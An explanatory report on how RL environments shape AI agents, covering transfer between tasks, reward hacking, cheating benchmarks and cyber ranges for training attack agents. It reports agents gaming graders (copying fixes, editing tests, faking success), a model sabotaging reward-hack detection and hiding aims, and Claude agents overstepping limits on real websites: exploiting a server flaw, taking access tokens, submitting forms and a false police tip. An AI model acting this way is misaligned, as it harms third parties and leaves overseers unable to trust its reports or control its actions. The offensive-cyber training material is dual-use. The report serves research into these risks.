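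The same researchers found that an agent's habits, such as repeating commands, predicted success better than which technical skills it used. Penalising repetition raised scores. Rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing made them check more often but did not raise their overall scores, which suggests that a habit associated with success does not always cause it. The checking result is a reason for caution about Mehta and colleagues' explanation, which relies partly on better checking.

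Training on a wider variety of environments also helps models handle new ones. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on smaller and larger collections of environments, with an otherwise identical setup, and tested them on 50 environments left out of training. All four did better with the larger collections. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues more generally that agents need practice under many different sets of rules, and that more attempts or more tasks under the same rules are no substitute.

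*Agent-World* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but its last step added only ten environments, so a small gain from that step is unsurprising.

These results partly support a 2025 prediction by Barnett and colleagues, who sell environments. They wrote that RL on a few narrow environments generalises poorly, but that training on thousands of diverse ones would produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

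Practice in one environment can worsen performance even in a similar one. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on the household tasks of ALFWorld and tested it on SciWorld, where an agent handles objects in a text-based laboratory. Its success rate on SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, lowered it only to 13.0%. How similar two environments look is evidently a poor guide to whether practice will carry over.

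### A different kind of activity

Liu and colleagues also compared shopping, household tasks and box-pushing, starting from a version of the model that had already had a little practice in WebShop. These are the success rates after further training in each environment:

| Trained on | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on WebShop | Tested on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
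| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Each model became much better at its own activity. Scores on household and shopping tasks fell whenever the model practised something else, while the Sokoban score hardly changed. Adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall, reduced some of these losses. With this change, the ALFWorld-trained model scored 23.8% on WebShop instead of 15.2%, which was still below its score before training.

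Such losses may be partly reversible. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. A short return to mathematics then raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04.

Practice at office work, by contrast, improved a model's programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out office tasks, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

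The trained model solved 77 software issues that the original had failed. The overall scores imply that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single training run by Surge AI, the same data seller. Before RL began, the model had also learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs on office tasks by a stronger model, so RL may not explain all of the improvement.

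Practice on games can help a model with reasoning problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested their game-trained model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and short problems, alongside copies trained on 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. The original model scored 56.0%, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%. But game practice made no clear difference to competition mathematics, where the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%, or to software engineering, where the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which could be chance.

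Other researchers did find gains in mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model improved on hard mathematics after training by imitation and RL on logic puzzles alone. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), practice at simple arcade games helped with mathematics, and different games helped with different parts of it. For example, a game about rotating objects improved reasoning about angles and lengths.

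One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Some experiments support this. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems but barely helped with code or science questions, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance. The founder's claim did not hold on Reasoning Gym, where mathematics practice carried over better than coding practice.

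Whether practice carries over may also depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

### Memorised answers, formatting and persistence

If the training data contained a test's questions, a model may score higher because it remembers the answers, not because its practice transferred. Tests set in fictional worlds rule this out, and new benchmarks make it less likely. Four of the six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues used came out after they had collected their training tasks, and the model improved on all four.

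Formatting can hide a skill or make one seem to appear. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a model trained on code sometimes formatted its answers to other questions in a way the grader couldn't read, so a low score reflected the format as well as the reasoning. A model that learns to give a readable answer before it reaches its output limit will also score higher, even if it reasons no better.

Scores depend heavily on the token limit. On Reasoning Gym, the original Qwen3.5-4B scored 21.2% with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and 56.0% with about 32,000. Game practice added 9.2 points at a limit of 8,000 tokens and 7.4 at 32,000, so most of the gain remained at the higher limit. But the copies trained on mathematics and code also improved, and part of all three gains could come from a shared effect of training, such as answering in the expected format. Researchers could check this by counting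 unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

It is hard to tell whether practice has made an agent more skilled or only more persistent. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), an agent practised using everyday applications, and its success rate rose from about 48% to 55% while its average response became five times as long. The untrained agent might have done as well if it had kept going. Allowing it equally long responses and prompting it to continue would test this.

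Mehta and colleagues' model improved while taking fewer steps, so extra steps do not explain their results. Its median run on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. The office-trained model looked things up about as often as before, but it ran formal tests in 73.3% of its software runs, up from 37.5%. Ritchie and colleagues accept that greater persistence could account for part of its gain. An agent that habitually tests its work still benefits from doing so in a new field, but it can acquire the habit only once, and the habit does not replace knowledge of how that field works.

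### Two readings of uneven ability

AI models are much better at some kinds of work than others, and one possible explanation is that they become good only at what they practise. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that developers train models specifically to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. The essay quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the improvement on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and example answers for the abilities being tested. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, draws on a similar view to argue that automated AI research would not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields.

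On the other reading, all fields improve, but at different rates. Coding is ahead because it offers plenty of practice, and the weaker fields will catch up later.

Benchmark scores alone can't establish whether practice carries over, because a sudden improvement at spreadsheets could come from training on coding or from spreadsheet environments the developer bought. A better test is to withhold one field from RL and see whether models improve at it anyway. Their score in that field should stay flat if models learn only what they practise, and rise if practice in other fields improves all fields at different rates, though probably by less than with direct practice.

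In the command-line experiment, fields left out of training still gained about four fifths as much as they did with practice, so practice can carry over between closely related software tasks. But narrow training can also make a model worse at other activities. Training on shopping more than halved one model's success at household tasks. Transfer seems to be common between related software tasks and unreliable between different activities.

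Running the same test on a frontier model would require its developer's help. Outsiders don't know which environments the developer used, so they can't tell which fields the model never practised. They could invent a game or a programming language after training ended and test successive models on it, but better pretraining would raise those scores too. To isolate the effect of practice, they would have to compare versions of one base model with different RL training.

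Experiments on small open models avoid this problem because researchers control what goes into RL. They can show that transfer is possible and which changes to the training increase it, but their numbers may not apply to frontier models. Frontier models may lose less, because the large losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from training a small model in one environment at a time, which a developer can avoid by mixing many fields. They may also gain less if they already have the working habits that account for much of the gain in smaller models, though the Kimi result suggests that even a trillion-parameter model still had some of these habits to learn. All of these tests took place inside software, so they provide little evidence of how well practice carries over to robots or to real computer networks with defenders.

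## What agents learn when the grader can be cheated

Practice can teach an agent bad habits as well as good ones, because a grader checks only what its designer thought to check. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

The calendar program's developers fixed its leap-day crash long ago, and the project's history still contains their fix. If the task builder leaves that history in the sandbox, an agent can copy the fix and pass every test without working out what was wrong. A researcher described this shortcut to Barber and Denain, whose interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task.

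### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the calendar task. Seven are honest and fail, and one copies the fix from the history and passes. GRPO gives the passing attempt a large weight, as it does with a learned grader's false pass. The agent becomes more likely to search the history and less likely to repeat what it did in the honest attempts, including any sensible steps.

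The damage is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose an agent copies the fix in 20% of its attempts and always passes when it does. Copying then accounts for 29% of its passes if its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, but 83% if they succeed only 5% of the time. An agent has the most to learn from tasks it can rarely do, and on those tasks cheating accounts for the largest share of its passes.

### How builders protect graders

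Du and colleagues measured several of these problems before they added defences to their coding environments:

| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| The agent downloads the real fix | 1.9% | Block the download with a firewall the agent can't change |
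| The grader itself applies the real fix | 2.5% | Remove the task |

In the last case, the fault lies in the grader, which repairs the program before testing it, so even an empty attempt passes. Since every attempt gets the same score, GRPO leaves the model unchanged. The task wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent to cheat.

Good work could also fail because some graders needed an internet connection and some projects had not installed completely. Du and colleagues prepackaged everything the graders needed and did not count failed installations or crashed sandboxes against the agent.

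The agents that trained with these defences improved at repairing software. But the defences only cover shortcuts the researchers had already noticed, and Du and colleagues say they can't guarantee that an agent won't find others.

### How often agents cheat

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that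 another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

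Rates also depend on what the agent has to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11%, compared with 4.1% on the other test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek models cheated 75% of the time, and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, first noticed the problem when agents were doing freelance projects. An agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Mazeika said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, so some cheating may come from unclear rules.

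For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in security exercises where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. A language model reviewed the records of each attempt for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, although none had been prompted to. The reviewing model can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than capability.

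In one AISI exercise, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A pass-or-fail grader gives no credit to an agent that recognises a task is impossible and stops.

Cheating can also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to measure learning. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for cases where agents solved benchmark tasks using information they were not meant to have, and had people check each case it reported. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, the source of most of the before-and-after coding scores above, so a gain on that benchmark may include some copying unless researchers blocked the shortcuts.

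### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tests whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also starts to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents about ways to fool coding tests, then trained it by RL in environments where they knew those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with a success signal, so that the testing software recorded a pass. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* notes that Anthropic had used these environments in developing its Claude models.

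The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. It cooperated with malicious people, which nobody had trained it to do. When researchers asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to seem harmless while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

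The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in those environments. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from its training text that people who cheat also tend to do other bad things, so rewarding cheating strengthens the other bad behaviour too, unless the cheating is permitted. Preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied also worked.

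However, changing the instructions does not make up for the lost practice. A model that passes by ending the program early learns very little about programming, whether or not it has permission, so solving both problems requires a better grader.

The experiment shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in normal training. The researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and chose environments where those tricks worked, so it learned to cheat much more readily than a model would in an environment with good defences.

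### Sandbox habits on real websites

In a sandbox, an agent can submit a form to see what happens, because the environment will reset. The habit that Zhu and colleagues warned about, repairing mistakes instead of avoiding them, is risky on a real website, which does not reset.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and has withheld most of the organisations' names.

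In one evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

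In other cases, models got around a restriction. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used the flaw to run its own commands there, and finished the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the location of a photograph but could not click through a local government's property map. It found access tokens in the website's settings file and took the map data directly from the server.

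The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about the case. The model submitted the tip form, writing as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model had been told not to create accounts, but its instructions didn't cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

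Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic attributes most of these actions to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. RL with a pass-or-fail grader could easily produce this habit, because an agent that stops at a refused request gets the same score as one that does the job badly. The cases fit that explanation but don't prove it, since vague instructions may have caused some of them. The false tip looks more like a model treating a real page as an exercise.

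Models can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found no other case as severe. Such serious incidents therefore seem very rare, though the search relied partly on Claude and could have missed some.

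Evidence from ordinary users is less systematic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness, and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection can't show how often agents misbehave because it leaves out sessions where nothing went wrong.

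### Lost practice and dangerous habits

When an agent cheats, the number of rollouts overstates how much useful experience it has had. If NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had earned its scores by cheating in 5% of its 1.2 million training rollouts, it would have learned the wrong lesson from 60,000 attempts. The loss would probably be worse on the hardest tasks. More computing power won't fix this, because someone has to find the shortcuts and rebuild the graders. Still, the loss is only partial, since Sun and colleagues' agent improved despite its unreliable grader.

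The worry about catastrophe is that cheap practice may produce capable agents that disregard what people want. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

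The incidents on real websites support part of this argument. Agents got around restrictions and used systems without permission, but they did so to finish jobs people had given them, and none of these cases shows an agent trying to gain lasting power. Anthropic's 2025 experiment comes closer to Christiano's concern, because the model in it reasoned about hidden aims and sabotaged safety work.

Cheating has also declined in some models, so RL does not inevitably produce it. In Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, when Anthropic replayed versions of its security incidents, newer models still took severely harmful actions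 in 31% to 33% of replays, down from 82%.

A lower cheating rate does not necessarily mean less harm. AISI points out that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often. Agents are also doing more work, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, an agent that handled 10,000 tasks like Gray Swan's would cheat on about 80.

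## Cyber ranges and capture-the-flag exercises as training grounds for attack agents

Breaking into computers can be practiced more realistically than any other dangerous skill, because the target is itself software. If a company's mail server runs a version of a program that has a security flaw, a copy of that version in a sandbox has the same flaw, and an attack that works on the copy will usually work on the server if the settings match.

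However, an intrusion takes more than exploiting one flaw. The attacker has to find a way in, move from the first machine to more important ones, and avoid detection. Practice environments reproduce these tasks with varying success.

### Simulators, puzzles and ranges

Abstract network simulators model machines without running real software. In CybORG, a widely used one, each machine is a set of variables that the program changes as an attacker and a defender act. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) added an action for installing security updates. Each machine has a probability that an attack on it fails, which an update raises by 0.3 and an attack lowers by 0.35. Real updates don't wear off when somebody attacks the machine, so a defender trained on this rule could learn to reinstall the same update after every attack.

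Simulators make up for this with speed. Jankowski (2026) reports in *NetForge RL* that a laptop-class processor can run 4,096 copies of a simplified network at once, at about 250,000 steps per second. The full version, which also generates the kind of security logs a human defender would read, runs at about 144 steps per second. The simplified version replaces the logs with one alert number per machine. An agent trained in one version does not work in the other.

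A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security competition puzzle in which the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a secret string called the flag. CTFs run real programs, usually in a container, and the grader only has to check the string. But each puzzle is small, and its author has made sure it can be solved.

A cyber range connects several machines into a network. The ranges below run real software, and an agent has to use each machine it takes over to reach the next. The table grades the three kinds of environment, and a company's live network, on the five conditions of cheap experience:

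| Condition | Abstract simulator | CTF container | Range | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 250,000 steps a second | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, plus setup | Hours to weeks |
| Parallel copies | Thousands on one processor | Many, at one or two containers each | Fewer, at up to dozens of machines each | None |
| Free resets | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rebuilding the network | No |
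| Automatic grading | Yes, with points the designers chose | Yes, by checking the flag | Yes, by flags or machines taken over | No |
| Fidelity | Low | Real software, artificial puzzle | Real software and networks, usually no defenders | Complete |

### Turning puzzles into training data

CTF-Dojo, a project from Amazon Web Services, shows how little manual work developers may need to build this kind of practice. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 puzzles from a public archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. The archive holds the puzzle files, but an expert can take up to an hour to get one puzzle running. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model read the files and write the instructions for building a container. A program then checked that the container started and answered over the network.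 They repeated the process three times, and 650 of the 658 puzzles passed every time.

Two open models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the puzzles, with up to 40 turns per attempt. To get more successes, the researchers gave the models hints from human competitors' published solutions, which existed for 150 of the puzzles. They also varied details such as file locations between attempts. This raised the number of puzzles that Qwen3-Coder solved at least once in four attempts from 169 to 211, partly because a container that failed under one setup could work under another. Altogether, the models solved 274 puzzles in 1,006 successful attempts. The researchers kept at most two recordings of these attempts per puzzle and dropped very long ones, which left 486.

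They trained three Qwen3 models to imitate these recordings and tested them on puzzles from other competitions:

| Model | High-school level (91 puzzles) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

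Every score rose, although the gain of 12.5 points on the professional puzzles amounts to only five puzzles.

The three Qwen3 models were trained to imitate the recordings from live containers. They never had access to a container during training, and they learned nothing from failed attempts. RL would have let them practise on the puzzles, and they might have solved some of the 384 that neither of the other models could.

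The hints could also have caused the problem that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the two boxes, where an expert acts on knowledge that the learner can't see. Zhuo and colleagues deleted the hints from the recordings, so a student might see a model go straight to the right file without seeing why. The scores rose anyway, so the recordings must have contained a good deal worth copying.

An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, used no containers. It trained the same Qwen3 models on 9,464 recordings that language models had made up, and the largest model scored 33.4%, slightly more than the 31.9% CTF-Dojo reached with about a twentieth as many recordings. As with the learned simulators for coding, invented experience worked, but real experience seems to have been more useful per example.

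### Reinforcement learning in simulated networks

Zhuo and colleagues left RL on their puzzles for future work. Much of the published research on RL for network attack and defence uses abstract simulators instead. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) trained an attacker in CAGE 4, a CybORG scenario in which five agents defend a company network for 500 steps. A language model with fixed weights sets the attacker's goals, and a smaller controller learns by RL to choose each action. The controller earns points for progress, such as 5 for gaining access to a machine, and 1 point for acting in line with the language model's goal.

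The combination was effective against one of the strongest published defenders, while language models alone failed to sustain a multi-stage attack. But the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and frontier models have since carried out much longer attacks in ranges without defenders. The failure was therefore probably due more to the models' small size than to a limitation of language models in general.

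Defenders can train in the same simulators. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in two of these simulators for up to 2.5 million steps and compared scoring rules, with 25 training runs for each setup. Designers usually deduct points for every compromised machine and for some of the defender's own actions. In one of the simulators, defenders did better on average with a simpler rule, which added a point for each step with no machines compromised and deducted a point for each step with all of them compromised.

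Bates and colleagues also found that the usual scores don't count an intrusion if the defender restores the machine in the same step that the attacker takes it over. In reality, the attacker might have copied the machine's files in that time.

It is unclear how much of this training would carry over to a real network. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 25 specialists in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* and divided the sim-to-real gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including differences in how users and attackers behave. The modelling gap comes from reducing the network to what an RL agent can handle, typically a list of numbers to observe and a small set of actions. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent can learn a simulator's quirks, do very well there, and then behave unpredictably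 on a real network.

A language-model agent reads the same text and types the same commands in a range as it would on a real network, so it avoids much of the modelling gap, although the virtualisation gap remains.

There is little direct evidence that skills learned in simulation transfer to real networks. Tholl and colleagues write that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG in real operations. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production that learned its responses through RL. They write that the case for such defenders rests almost entirely on simulators and small test networks.

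A November 2026 audit by Rice and colleagues shows that even the simulator scores are hard to interpret. They first reproduced the published results of CAGE 4's two reference defenders. KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert −131, where scores closer to zero are better. They then found that the simulator ignores any order to an agent that is still carrying out its previous one. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, whether the restoration goes ahead or the order is ignored, and the benchmark's published reward tables don't list the penalty in either case.

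These charges account for about 40 of the 51 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL in the audit's comparison. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy before sending it an order. When the researchers switched off this check in H-MARL, H-MARL lost another 146 points per episode, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions.

Scores also depend partly on luck. Two identical copies of a defender could score as much as 14.9 points apart, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard.

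Rice and colleagues also built a more aggressive attacker by changing how often the standard attacker chose each of its actions and which machines it preferred. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against it. The network and the available actions stayed the same, so this was a much smaller change than a defender would face outside the simulator.

### Attacks on whole networks

Ranges give a better idea of what current language models can do. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had become the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model,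 Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also measures time horizons on narrower security tasks, using the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of the usual 50%. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure their time horizons properly. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks longer than eight hours.

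AISI used its ranges for testing, but developers could use similar ones for RL. If a model finishes a range 30% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures about 94% of the time, so GRPO can learn from nearly every group. For a weaker model that never finishes, a grader could give partial credit for each of the 32 steps completed. Each attempt costs more than it would for most coding tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at customer prices, or $680 for a group of eight. One long run with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but that model didn't get as far.

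Cyber ranges have been scarce because experts had to build them by hand. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. One agent first attacks 257 vulnerable programs one at a time and records what access each attack needs and what access it provides. A second agent combines the programs into networks where each break-in makes the next one possible. It rejected 92% of the 23,789 combinations it considered. A third agent then attempts the whole attack on each remaining network, and the system keeps only the networks where it succeeds.

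This produced 1,148 ranges from 1,840 candidates. Setting up and checking each candidate took about 16 minutes, so processing all of them would take roughly three weeks one at a time, and much less in parallel. The ranges are less varied than their number suggests, because they contain 287 different attack routes, each in four versions with different surrounding machines, and all follow one of five basic network designs.

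Jiang and colleagues tested frontier agents on these ranges, where an agent must get through three machines in a row. Of the runs that got through the first machine, 24.5% to 47.0% failed to complete the route. If the other two machines were equally hard, an agent got through each about 73% to 87% of the time. At those rates, it would get through ten more machines in 4% to 25% of attempts. The researchers also collected 5,541 recordings of attacks, each labelled with how far the attack got, which others could use for training.

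### What ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. The agent also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to find a way in. Jiang and colleagues kept only ranges with a route that another agent had already completed. A real network may have no such route, and an attacker can't know in advance how its owner has configured it.

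Ordinary users' activity can hide an intruder, and it also limits what a defender can do. Hicks and colleagues point out that without simulated users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that would disrupt everyone's work. NetForge adds background activity for this reason, and in one scenario it gives a defender 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and takes away 2 for isolating a clean one. In a real company, the harm from a mistake depends on what the machine is used for.

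The results could change a great deal if being noticed had consequences. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 2% chance of alerting a defender who would end the attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.98³² ≈ 0.52, so a model that now succeeds 60% of the time would succeed about 31% of the time. With a 10% chance per step, it would succeed about 2% of the time. An agent might learn to be more careful if it lost points for each alert, but it has no reason to do so when it practises without that penalty.

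Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested the effect of defenders directly. They ran a language-model attacker on the same networks with and without language-model defenders, which could secure machines and respond while the attack was under way:

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source range, 6 machines | All flags captured | None |
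| Open-source range, 30 machines | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company exercise, 13 machines | 11 machines taken over | 45% fewer |

The figures for the open-source ranges come from the most effective of three defender placements. In one of the three, a single defender had full control of every machine, which few real defenders have. The researchers work for a security AI company and a supplier of ranges, so they have a commercial interest in more demanding exercises. Still, the effect is large, and it suggests that success rates on undefended ranges are weak evidence of how attack agents would perform on well-defended networks.

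Defending also seems to need a less capable model than attacking in some settings. On the open-source ranges, the company's own small model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as an attacker, but as a defender it protected as many as Claude Opus 4.6. In the company exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of a system. The attacker took control of 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

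Some defensive work is also easy to grade outside a range. *Minerva* (2026), for example, uses RL to train models to sort reports of attacks into standard categories. A program compares each label with the correct one and gives partial credit for near misses.

Connecting ranges to the internet could make them more realistic, but resetting a range would then no longer undo everything an agent did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

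### Attacks and defences in the real world

There is some evidence that agents' skills carry over to live networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network with 8,000 machines, where ARTEMIS, a group of cooperating language-model agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants at finding weaknesses.

Mythos Preview has a more extensive record because Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding flaws from writing programs that exploit them. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

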